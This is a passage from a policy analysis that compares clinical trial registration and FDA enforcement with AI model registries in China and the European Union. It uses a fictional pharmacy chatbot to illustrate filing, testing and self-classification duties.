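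Kaplan and Irvin also checked some rival explanations. New drugs would have more trouble beating effective older drugs than beating placebos, but the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60 per cent before 2000 and 64 per cent after). Industry funding, which was very common in the later trials, would tend to produce more positive results, not fewer. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had become much more involved in designing and running the trials, and standards for reporting them had become stricter. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause, since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000.

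Twelve of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding by 1996, before Congress ordered the registry, so they were registered before publication but can't have been registered before they began. An entry made halfway through a trial still limits what the researchers can do later, though less than one made at the start. Very large trials also often find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive results from 57 to 8 per cent, but the size of the fall is not a measure of its effect.

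### Switched outcomes and late entries

More direct evidence comes from comparing individual articles with the plans behind them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For the 29 trials whose protocol, or detailed written plan, was public before the trial started, the team took the planned outcomes from that. For the rest, they used the registry, including older versions of entries that sponsors had since changed.

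Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, and CONSORT, the standard the team applied, allows changes if the article declares them. Many articles didn't declare them. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying that they were new.

The team found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 trials (87 per cent). This figure overstates the problem, because the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes and omitting one was enough to count. A more serious failure, where the article left out a planned primary outcome altogether, occurred in only 13 trials (19 per cent).

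The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *BMJ* posted all seven of theirs online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial.

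The journals' rule got trials registered, but these responses suggest that some editors did not think it was their job to hold authors to their entries. The editors had one fair complaint, that entries can be vague or out of date. Goldacre and colleagues themselves found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. When an entry can be read in several ways, it is hard to show that researchers departed from it.

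Some sponsors also registered too late for their entries to be useful. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in journals in 2008. Fewer than half, 147, had been registered with a clearly stated primary outcome before the trial ended. They found no registration for 89 trials, and another 48 were registered after the trial was over. Of the 147 properly registered trials, 46 showed a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes.

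A sponsor that registers a trial after seeing the results can name whichever outcome came out best and appear to have chosen it in advance. Readers could not tell such an entry from an honest one by the registration number alone. ClinicalTrials.gov records when each entry arrived and keeps earlier versions, so anyone who checks can see whether an entry was late or altered. Mathieu and colleagues needed those dates to separate late entries from timely ones.

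### Overdue results

Missing results are much easier to find than switched outcomes, because a computer can compare a trial's completion date with today's date and check whether the sponsor has submitted results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre ran this check in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) on 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of the trials on time and 64 per cent in total. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than sponsors with few.

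The Oxford tracker applies this method continuously and lists overdue trials by sponsor. It was built because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The FDA (2026) has since reported that, in an internal analysis, 29.6 per cent of the trials "highly likely" to have a duty to report had submitted no results. An independent tracker put the share at 21.5 per cent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) by the campaign group TranspariMED.

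The two estimates differ partly because nobody can reliably tell from the registry which trials the law covers. The law doesn't require results from most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. Whether it requires them from a particular trial depends on the trial's type, whether the FDA regulates the product and sometimes whether the FDA has approved it. The FDA says that software can't reliably determine which trials are covered and that its staff have to read confidential documents about each one. TranspariMED blames this difficulty on the way Congress wrote the law. The estimates may also cover different periods, since the FDA didn't say which years it counted.

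Even so, the registry lets researchers estimate compliance to within several percentage points, whereas the researchers who studied New York's hiring law could not calculate a compliance rate. Both 2026 estimates are lower than the 36 per cent that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019. Reporting seems to have improved over those years, during which the FDA fined nobody, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the methods differ.

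### Eight formal notices and no fines

The FDA deals with missing results in stages. It first sends a pre-notice, a letter that tells the sponsor about a possible violation and gives it 30 days before the agency reviews the trial again. If the sponsor doesn't correct the problem and the FDA concludes that the sponsor has broken the law, the agency issues a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has another 30 days before it can face a fine. In March 2026 the agency added an informal reminder before the pre-notice.

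| Stage | How often the FDA has used it |
|---|---|
| Informal reminder | More than 2,200 companies and researchers, on 30 March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | 232 between 2013 and April 2026 |
| Formal notice | 8 between April 2021 and April 2026 |
| Fine | None by May 2026 |

The counts of notices come from a law firm's commentary, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties lists the same number of formal notices, and its column for the amount of any fine is empty in every row. Two of the eight recipients are individual doctors and six are companies or foundations. The list includes no university and none of the largest drug companies.

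Enforcement has had some success. When the FDA replied to critics in 2024, it had issued five formal notices, and all five cases had been settled without a fine. The agency also describes its pre-notices as very effective. Sponsors usually seem to respond to a letter that names their own trial, perhaps because a fine could follow.

The main weakness of pre-notices is that few sponsors receive them. The FDA has sent about 18 a year, while its reminders in 2026 concerned more than 3,000 trials. Not all of those sponsors had broken the law, since some had submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks and others may have had no duty to report. Even if only half of the 3,000 trials were violations, the FDA would need more than 80 years to send a pre-notice for each at its past rate. A sponsor deciding whether to spend staff time on an overdue report could reasonably expect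 not to receive a pre-notice.

In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

How much a reminder can achieve depends on why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies were suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who advise such companies, think concealment accounts for a limited number of cases. In their experience, sponsors miss deadlines because staff leave, because nobody knows whose job the report is or because the original sponsor no longer exists. TranspariMED takes a similar view of universities, where researchers gain little by writing up a trial that didn't work. DeVito and colleagues' finding that sponsors with many trials did best fits the administrative explanation, since those sponsors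 can afford staff to track deadlines. It doesn't rule out concealment in particular cases, and forgetfulness is a poor explanation for Turner and colleagues' table, in which nearly all the missing trials were unfavourable.

If most sponsors forgot to report, reminders should produce many of the missing results. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects hundreds of results, based on experience with European regulators. The group plans to request the list of sponsors that received reminders and check how many have since reported. Others are less hopeful. Christopher Morten, a law professor who worked on a petition for tougher enforcement, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to impose fines.

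### Why the FDA refused to do more

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, filed the petition in February 2023. It asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, issue formal notices more readily when sponsors ignored the pre-notices, and fine sponsors that still didn't comply. It also asked for a public list of pre-notices and new guidance on which trials the agency would pursue first.

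A year later the FDA granted the public list, which it had already put online, and refused most of the rest. It gave several reasons:

- Its staff also have to deal with other violations, including some that inspectors find at trial sites, and it puts its resources where it expects the greatest benefit to public health.
- Staff must confirm by hand that the law covers each trial before they send a pre-notice.
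- Sponsors that are working on a late report should have time to finish it.
- To impose a fine, the agency must gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a government board and after that to a federal court.
- The Supreme Court has held that agencies are generally free to decide whether to take enforcement action.

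The cost of manual checks is a real obstacle, and it follows from how Congress defined the trials that the law covers. The FDA's 2026 reminders avoided this cost. The agency later told *Undark* magazine, in a statement that TranspariMED quotes, that it had searched the registry for trials that were probably subject to a duty to report and sent automated emails without individual review. The emails asked sponsors to check their own position, so the FDA didn't need to prove anything. It could probably have sent such emails years earlier, but it said that it had never before conducted broad, targeted outreach of this kind by email.

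The argument about the cost of fines is weaker. Holding a hearing for every late trial would be expensive, but a few well-chosen cases could change what thousands of other sponsors expect. The strongest cases would also be fairly simple, since the main facts are a date and a missing report. Sponsors could still dispute whether the law covers a trial, so the FDA would have to choose trials that the law clearly covers.

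The agency and the petitioners also disagreed about priorities. The petition put publicly funded trials of approved drugs first, because patients already take those drugs. The FDA concentrates on unapproved products, partly because it publishes its own detailed reviews of the drugs it approves. The antidepressant study gives good reason to doubt that those reviews are enough. The FDA had approved the 12 drugs and reviewed their trials, yet the journals still gave doctors an inflated picture of how well the drugs worked.

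According to the FDA's letter, fewer than 5 per cent of the pre-notices had resulted from inspections or complaints. Nearly all the others came from the agency's analysis of ClinicalTrials.gov data together with its own files. Its inspectors had visited more than 430 sponsors and researchers since 2017 and found few violations, though they probably see a different mix of sponsors from those on the overdue list.

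### How far the comparison with AI holds

If the fictional Harbour Software tests its chatbot Dose on 20 sets of questions and publishes only the best result, it is doing what trial researchers did when they picked an outcome after seeing the data. A registry could make this harder by requiring Harbour to name the questions, the measure of error and the pass mark before it runs the test. Officials would have to compare the published result with the registry entry, which medical journals often failed to do. The registry would also need to keep dated versions of the entry so that Harbour couldn't change its plan unnoticed.

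AI model registries could also share the FDA's trouble with coverage. If a duty depends on a fact that the registry entry doesn't contain, officials must investigate every case before they can write to anyone. A duty based on training compute would largely avoid this problem, because McKernon and colleagues' form records compute, but officials would still have to investigate if a duty depended on how customers use a system.

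Most of the findings about trials came from outsiders. The FDA held the antidepressant data, but university researchers compared it with the journals, and the Oxford group tracked overdue results for years before the agency published a figure. Outsiders could do this because the law requires outcomes, dates and results to be posted online. They could do almost none of this for AI models if registry entries were confidential, as McKernon and colleagues propose.

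The comparison becomes weaker once a product is on the market. A trial follows a protocol and then ends, which sets the reporting deadline, and its result remains a fact about that trial. Dose has no end date, and Harbour may update it every week. The company that supplies its model may also replace the model without Harbour changing the product's name. A test from January may then provide little evidence about the version that pharmacies use in June.

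Regulators could require reports on fixed dates, as McKernon and colleagues do with their twice-yearly updates, or after every major change. With fixed dates, a missing report is as easy to spot as an overdue trial result, but a faulty version could be on sale for months before the next report is due. Requiring a report after each major change would give earlier warning, but Harbour would decide what counted as major, a weakness shared by Ball and Ramakrishnan's company reports.

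A trial also tests one treatment in a defined group of patients, so its researchers can choose a primary outcome that most doctors would accept. Dose has a natural primary outcome too, the share of its answers that give a wrong dose. But the general-purpose model inside Dose is also used to write software, summarise contracts and help pupils with homework, so no single outcome would cover it. The model's developer could register 50 tests, but unless it had to publish all 50 results, it could select the flattering ones, as trial researchers did. The tests would also miss any uses that nobody had thought of when the developer chose them.

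Drug companies give the FDA detailed, confidential trial data because they can't sell a new drug without its approval, and FDA staff use that data to check what sponsors enter in the public registry. An authority that only registered AI models would have no such data, so it would need another way to check entries, such as access to the models so that its staff could repeat the tests.

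## What does China's filing system let its regulator do?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can test a company's own chatbot before the company offers it to the public in mainland China, which a registry alone would not allow. Officials can log in and question the chatbot, and may require the company to change it until they are satisfied. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services (which produce text, images, audio or video) had completed this procedure, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*.

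### Two filings for one chatbot

Suppose Harbour Software, the fictional maker of the pharmacy chatbot Dose, opens a subsidiary in Shanghai and prepares a Chinese version. It downloads a freely available model, trains it further on pharmacy textbooks and runs it on its own servers. Dose will probably need two filings.

The algorithm filing comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and later regulations extended it to software that generates content. Harbour enters its name, the form of the service and the type of algorithm in an online system, and uploads its own assessment of the algorithm's security. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment studied the system's user manual and report in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) that companies must also name each dataset they used for training, give its source and disclose whether the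 algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Companies do not appear to have to submit their code.

The public sees much less of this information. The first 30 public entries, from August 2022, usually filled a single page. The social network Weibo described its "hot search" list as the sum of three kinds of popularity, multiplied by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula.

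The generative AI filing is much harder. Its legal basis is the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The measures only require providers to carry out a security assessment and follow the 2022 filing procedure, but the CAC built a second procedure alongside it. The fullest account of the second procedure in English is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. One of them explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

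Harbour would apply to the CAC's Shanghai office with a set of documents:

| Document | What it would cover for Dose |
|---|---|
| Security self-assessment | Harbour's own tests for unlawful content, discrimination, privacy breaches and false answers |
| Service agreement | The terms that users accept |
| Data labelling rules | How Harbour's staff marked examples in the training data |
| Keyword list | Words that cause Dose to block a question or an answer |
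| Test questions | Questions that Dose should refuse, and questions that it should answer |

Harbour needs both kinds of test question because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse. Dose might have to refuse a request for instructions on making an illegal drug, but it should still tell an adult how much paracetamol is safe to take. A keyword list that blocked the names of opioids would stop it from answering a cancer patient who asked about one.

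Harbour also gives the provincial office test accounts. Officials, or contractors working for them, ask Dose their own questions. If they dislike the answers, Harbour adjusts the model or its filters and the testers try again, possibly several times. The CAC doesn't publish the tests, but everyone interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that the content of the answers would matter most.

This lets officials compare an entry with the product. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that sells help with the procedure, companies often face delays because their paperwork describes a control that is missing or doesn't work in the test version. If Harbour wrote that Dose warns users about dangerous drug combinations, a tester could check in a few minutes whether it does. The officials who ran the drug trial registry had no comparably quick way to check a sponsor's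 account of its outcomes.

When the officials are satisfied, Dose gets a filing number. Harbour must display the number and the model's name in a prominent place or on the product's details page. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time there to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Dose might still need separate approval as a health service, since the filing doesn't replace industry-specific licences.

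Harbour's duties continue after launch. Sabio writes that providers must reassess a service after a material update and report changes to the information they filed. Apple completed a filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in July 2026, and by November it had completed another to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline that the Chinese business news site Yicai ran alongside *133 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in September and October* (2026).

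The CAC's latest notice records that only one service changed its filed information in two months, when the list held more than 1,100 services. Developers update their models far more often than that. Some may file a new version as a new service, and officials may handle other updates without announcing them. Either way, an outsider can't assume that the version offered under a filing number is the one officials tested.

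### The lighter route for applications

Harbour could avoid the full filing by using another company's model that has already been filed. If Dose only sends each question to that model and passes back the answer, Harbour just has to register Dose as an application with the local office. Officials then ask who runs the application, which filed model it calls, what it does and how its operator handles safety, as the lawyers Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026) explain in *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*.

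Harbour could write its own instructions for the model, or connect it to a library of drug leaflets, and would usually stay on the lighter route. Training the model further could require a full filing, but Zhu and Lü say that no published rule fixes how much training turns an application into a new model. Sabio tells companies to expect a full filing if they change the model's parameters at all. Harbour would first have to judge for itself whether its changes require a full filing, and the lighter route gives it a reason to describe them as minor.

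An application that calls a foreign model with no Chinese filing generally can't use this route. A company that built its product on ChatGPT would normally have to switch to a filed model, or seek a full filing with technical evidence from the foreign developer.

Some companies have assumed that the model developer's filing covers every product built on the model. Zhu and Lü describe one whose application used a filed model. During an inspection, the local office told the company to correct its mistake by filing or registering the application as well. Zhu and Lü think regulators need to know both who made a model and which products offer it to the public. Up-to-date records would also help with a recall, because officials could look up every application registered as using a faulty model.

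### Is it registration or a licence?

Scholars disagree about whether to call the system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers' observations, has written that many AI firms need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan has written that officials treated the procedure more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise quotes both and tries to resolve the disagreement.

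The text of the rules supports Zhang's view. The 2022 rules let a provider file up to ten working days after its service begins, so they can't have been designed to stop anyone from launching a service. The 2023 measures refer to the same procedure. Bit Wise's interviewees also saw the older algorithm filing as largely a formality.

Practice supports Sheehan's view, at least for companies that run their own models. Officials test the product before launch, ask for changes and can withhold its filing number. Bit Wise concludes that officials can keep a service offline if its content controls or other safety measures don't satisfy them. This account draws on 2024 interviews with lawyers, who described the procedure as constantly changing, but Sabio's August 2026 guide describes the same combination of live testing and repeated corrections.

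On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered services related to ChatGPT, on the ground that they lacked the necessary permits. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) quotes the operator's explanation, which mentions a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a different authority from the CAC. The CAC's own measures did not take effect until two weeks later. The removals show that app stores would enforce the state's paperwork requirements, but they reveal little about how the CAC handled filings, so they support Sheehan's case less than they seem to.

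Sheehan's description fits the full filing better, while Zhang's fits the algorithm filing and probably the lighter registration of applications. Dose would therefore need something close to a licence if Harbour trained its own model, and something closer to ordinary registration if it called a model that had already been filed.

A lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass can adjust its model and try again. This may leave companies worse off than under an open licensing system, since a company that never receives a refusal may have no decision to appeal and no written reasons to answer. Officials could delay an unwelcome product for months without having to defend a ban.

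Bit Wise suggests that the burden of filing may lead some developers to concentrate on business customers, or to launch abroad while they wait. A lawyer said that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings in 2024 and was considering full checks for high-risk models only. That August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs.

### 1,245 successes and an unknown number of failures

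By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had full filings and another 955 applications had registered by the lighter route. Many articles still give the 30 June figures of 988 and 598. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Period | New full filings | New application registrations |
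|---|---|---|
| 2025, average for two months | 74 | 55 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |

The figures for the first four months come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its earlier summary for January and February. Yicai reported the figures for the next four months in *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026) and *124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026).

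The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can tell from these numbers how hard it is to pass. The 133 services that completed a filing in September and October could have come from 140 applicants, in which case almost all succeeded, or from 500, in which case about a quarter did.

In May 2024, the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 per cent of them had completed a filing, according to Bit Wise. The remaining 55 per cent is not a failure rate, partly because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had a filing, about 56 per cent of the rest did. Some of the other models without a filing were probably still waiting, and some developers may not have applied.

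Even a list of every applicant would not settle what counts as failure, since a company can keep revising its model indefinitely. Officials could publish more useful figures, such as how many applications have been open for over six months, how many rounds of testing each one took and how many companies gave up. Beijing's two-month average is no substitute, because it presumably covers only applications that received a filing number and so would leave out the companies that have waited longest.

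The public list also can't show how many services have broken the rule by not filing. Someone who finds an AI application without a number still has to find out whether it serves the public in mainland China. New York's hiring law left outsiders with much the same problem. The CAC does benefit from requiring applications to display their numbers, because an inspector or an app store can check a product on the spot, without first compiling a list of everyone who must file.

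### Campaigns against unfiled services

The CAC enforces many of its rules through campaigns, in which local offices and large platforms concentrate on a set of problems for several months. The official results count unfiled services together with forged videos, pornography and abusive accounts, so the totals give little information about the enforcement of filing rules.

Early cases involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in mainland China. In the first half of 2024, the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators for providing access to it without authorisation, Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*.

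A national campaign in 2025 included unregistered AI services among its targets. The regulator's Shanghai office reported more than 820,000 illegal posts removed, more than 1,400 accounts penalised and about 2,700 AI agents taken down, but only three services penalised after failing to meet registration requirements, according to TechNode. That November, the same office told app stores to remove 54 apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices, MLex reported in *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). MLex described the apps as noncompliant, which could mean they lacked a filing or broke another rule.

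The CAC then began a four-month campaign on 30 April 2026. The first phase covered missing filings, weak safety checks, unsafe training data and poor labelling of AI-generated content, and the second covered harmful content, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026).

| Campaign | Reported results | What concerned missing filings |
|---|---|---|
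| Shanghai, 2025 | 820,000 posts, 1,400 accounts and 2,700 AI agents | Three services penalised |
| National, first phase, 2026 | Over 14,000 AI products, 6 million posts and 26,000 accounts | One of the main targets, with no separate count |
| National, second phase, 2026 | 5.61 million posts, 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps | None of the seven types of case that the CAC described |

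The national results come from two official statements carried by Xinhua, the state news agency, in its report on the first phase (2026) and its report on the second phase (2026). The 14,000 products in the first phase include websites, apps and agents with any of the problems that the phase covered, so some may have had a filing but broken another rule. Neither statement names a company that the CAC punished for failing to file.

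The cases named or described elsewhere also mostly concern content. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a district of Chongqing penalised an AI platform that lacked the required security and moderation systems and whose chat function had produced prohibited material. Lawyers at Fangda Partners warn that the CAC may take down services that haven't filed, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stakes with the founder of a service called Alien Chat, who is facing prosecution, but the charge concerns pornographic material that the AI generated.

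If Harbour launched Dose in Shanghai without filing, with few users and inoffensive answers, an order to file would therefore be more likely than a heavy penalty. But the CAC can act much faster than the FDA can impose a fine. Shanghai's office only had to instruct the app stores, and Huawei's store added a check for filings during the 2026 campaign.

The increase in registrations suggests that the pressure worked. New application registrations rose from 49 in the two months before the campaign to 224 in September and October, and full filings rose from 72 to 133. The largest increase came a few months after the campaign began, which is consistent with companies responding and then needing time to complete the paperwork.

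Other causes probably contributed. Companies were launching more AI products anyway, and local offices announce registrations in batches, so one large batch can distort a two-month figure. Beijing announced 106 at once in November. Companies also have a financial reason to use filed models. A development zone in Beijing refunds up to half the cost of using an AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only if the model has a CAC filing, according to the zone's *Guide to AI "Model Vouchers" for the First Half of 2026*.

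### Rules that a test account can check

Officials can enforce rules about a chatbot's answers fairly easily because they can see a violation on the screen. They also have Harbour's keyword list and test questions. If Dose later answers a question that Harbour promised in its documents it would refuse, officials know which company is responsible and can compare the promise with the product's behaviour.

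The same method could enforce a rule on medical accuracy. A tester could ask Dose 1,000 dosage questions and have a pharmacist mark the answers. According to Sabio, the self-assessment covers false answers, but a provincial office that concentrates on political and unlawful content may not have the time or the pharmacists to repeat such a test.

Rules about training are much harder to check by chatting with a model. The national standard behind the filing asks developers to have procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of their training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In its introduction, CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements in such a fast and competitive industry. Still, Chinese developers have to explain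 where their data came from, whereas McKernon and colleagues would leave sources out of their proposed registry. If a publisher later proved that a developer had used its books, officials could check whether the developer had disclosed them.

Officials also need to understand what companies send them, or a longer form will be of little help. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting in which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. That was in the system's first year, and the agency may have hired more specialists since.

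The biggest gap is that the 2023 measures don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could train a model capable of planning cyberattacks and let its own staff use it for months without making a generative AI filing. The American proposals that don't require a filing until deployment have a similar gap.

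The trigger also doesn't depend on how capable a model is. Dose could face the full procedure while a far more capable model used only internally faced none. Bit Wise suggests that access before release could become a strong tool for controlling the risks of frontier models. The CAC already has the test accounts, but it would need authority to examine models before companies used them internally, and testers who could recognise a dangerous scientific capability.

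### Political control

Because the regulator can hold back a chatbot until its answers are acceptable, it can also use the system for censorship. China's rules require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", and officials use unpublished tests to check answers before the public sees them. Sheehan and Du observe that the government, and ultimately the Communist Party, decides what counts as a security risk. Citizens see a less detailed version of the entry and have no role in judging whether an algorithm treats people fairly.

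The campaign group Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of AI systems. Censorship of this kind can be harder to notice than the removal of a post, which someone may have read or copied before it disappeared. A user who asks a chatbot about a forbidden subject and gets a bland answer may not realise that anything is missing. Developers also have a reason to block more than officials demand, because every extra round of testing delays the launch. Requiring a chatbot to answer certain questions limits this excess blocking only if some of those questions are politically sensitive.

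Supporters of AI registries elsewhere can reply that listing AI systems doesn't censor them. New York City's directory of its agencies' tools, for example, gives officials no power to stop a private chatbot from discussing politics. China's system results in censorship because officials can delay a launch at their discretion, based on secret tests and without a formal refusal that a company could challenge.

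But some Western proposals would give officials part of the same power. Under Hadfield's plan for suspending registrations, a government that disliked a model's answers about an election might find a safety reason to suspend the model's registration. The 2023 Carnegie proposal is safer in this respect because it would allow de-registration only for faulty disclosure. A broader power would need published tests, written reasons, a right of appeal, and courts willing to rule against the government. A confidential registry would make abuse harder to detect, since outsiders couldn't compare the official reason for a suspension with the developer's entry.

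## Who decides what enters the European Union's AI registry?

In the European Union, the company that sells an AI system makes the first decision about whether it belongs in the registry. For most uses, officials do not test the system beforehand, unlike in China, where the regulator tests chatbots. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, providers of systems for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or policing, must register those systems in an EU database. Developers of the largest general-purpose models instead notify the European Commission, the EU's executive.

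### The database for high-risk systems

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is meant for a use listed in Annex III. Those uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The database covers only the Annex III uses. If the fictional pharmacy chatbot Dose counted as a medical device that needs outside certification, it could be high-risk and still not appear in the database.

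Article 49 of the AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its system before putting the system on the market or into service, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Public bodies that use a high-risk system must also register, select the provider's entry and record their use. Private deployers may do so voluntarily, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. If a supermarket chain buys a CV-sorting tool, the registry will show who sells the tool but probably not that the supermarket uses it. An official investigating the supermarket's hiring would have to ask the supermarket, or ask the seller for a list of customers.

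Annex VIII lists what an entry must contain. The provider of a high-risk system gives its own contact details and the system's trade name, intended purpose and current status, along with a short description of the system's data and logic and the countries where it is available. The provider also submits any certificate from an outside body, the instructions for use and a copy of its declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Public deployers add summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments.

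The annex doesn't require test results, the number of users or the name of the model inside the system. Officials could use the database to find a provider and its declaration, but not to calculate incidents per user. If a popular model turned out to be faulty, they couldn't look up every product built on it.

Anyone can read most of the database, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Unlike public entries, those in the secure section leave out the description of the system's data and logic, the declaration of conformity and the summaries of the deployer's assessments. The officials who supervise the police therefore find less there than anyone can read about a recruitment tool, and would have to request the rest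 case by case. Secrecy about police methods is a reason to keep such facts from the public, but it doesn't explain leaving them out of entries that only officials can read. Providers register critical infrastructure systems, such as those for electricity supply, nationally instead of in the EU database.

### Harbour classifies a CV-sorting tool

Suppose Harbour Software starts selling a program called Shortlist to recruiters. Harbour first has to decide whether Annex III covers Shortlist. This depends on the program's intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. If Harbour sells Shortlist for sorting CVs, the annex applies. If Harbour sells it as a general document search tool and some recruiters use it on CVs, Harbour can argue that the annex doesn't apply and that it doesn't have to register the program.

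A system that falls under Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system has to meet at least one of the four conditions listed in the article.

| Condition | A version of Shortlist that might qualify |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form |
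| It improves the result of work that a person has already completed | It corrects the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | It points out, after a hiring round, that one recruiter rejected far more applicants than usual |
| It prepares for an assessment | It translates CVs into the recruiter's language |

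None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where the term covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. A version of Shortlist that scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every CV and often ignores the score. The profiling rule depends mainly on what the software does, which an official can check by using it. Wright and colleagues recommended a test of this kind for New York's hiring law.

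Some versions of Shortlist would be harder to classify. Suppose one version separates applicants with a driving licence from those without. Harbour could call this a narrow procedural task, since the program only looks up a fact. But if the recruiter never looks at the applicants without a licence, the program's sorting determines who gets an interview. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. After the July amendments, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the guidelines as a draft.

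If Harbour concludes that Shortlist is exempt, it must write down its assessment before the launch and hand it over if a national authority asks. No official has to approve the assessment. Article 49(2) then requires Harbour to enter Shortlist in the same EU database and state which condition it relies on.

This entry partly solves the null compliance problem that arose under New York's hiring law, because a provider that claims the exemption has to identify itself and its product. The database still won't reveal a provider that decides Annex III doesn't apply to it at all, or one that ignores the Act.

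### Notification for the largest models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have less freedom to classify themselves. The Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will.

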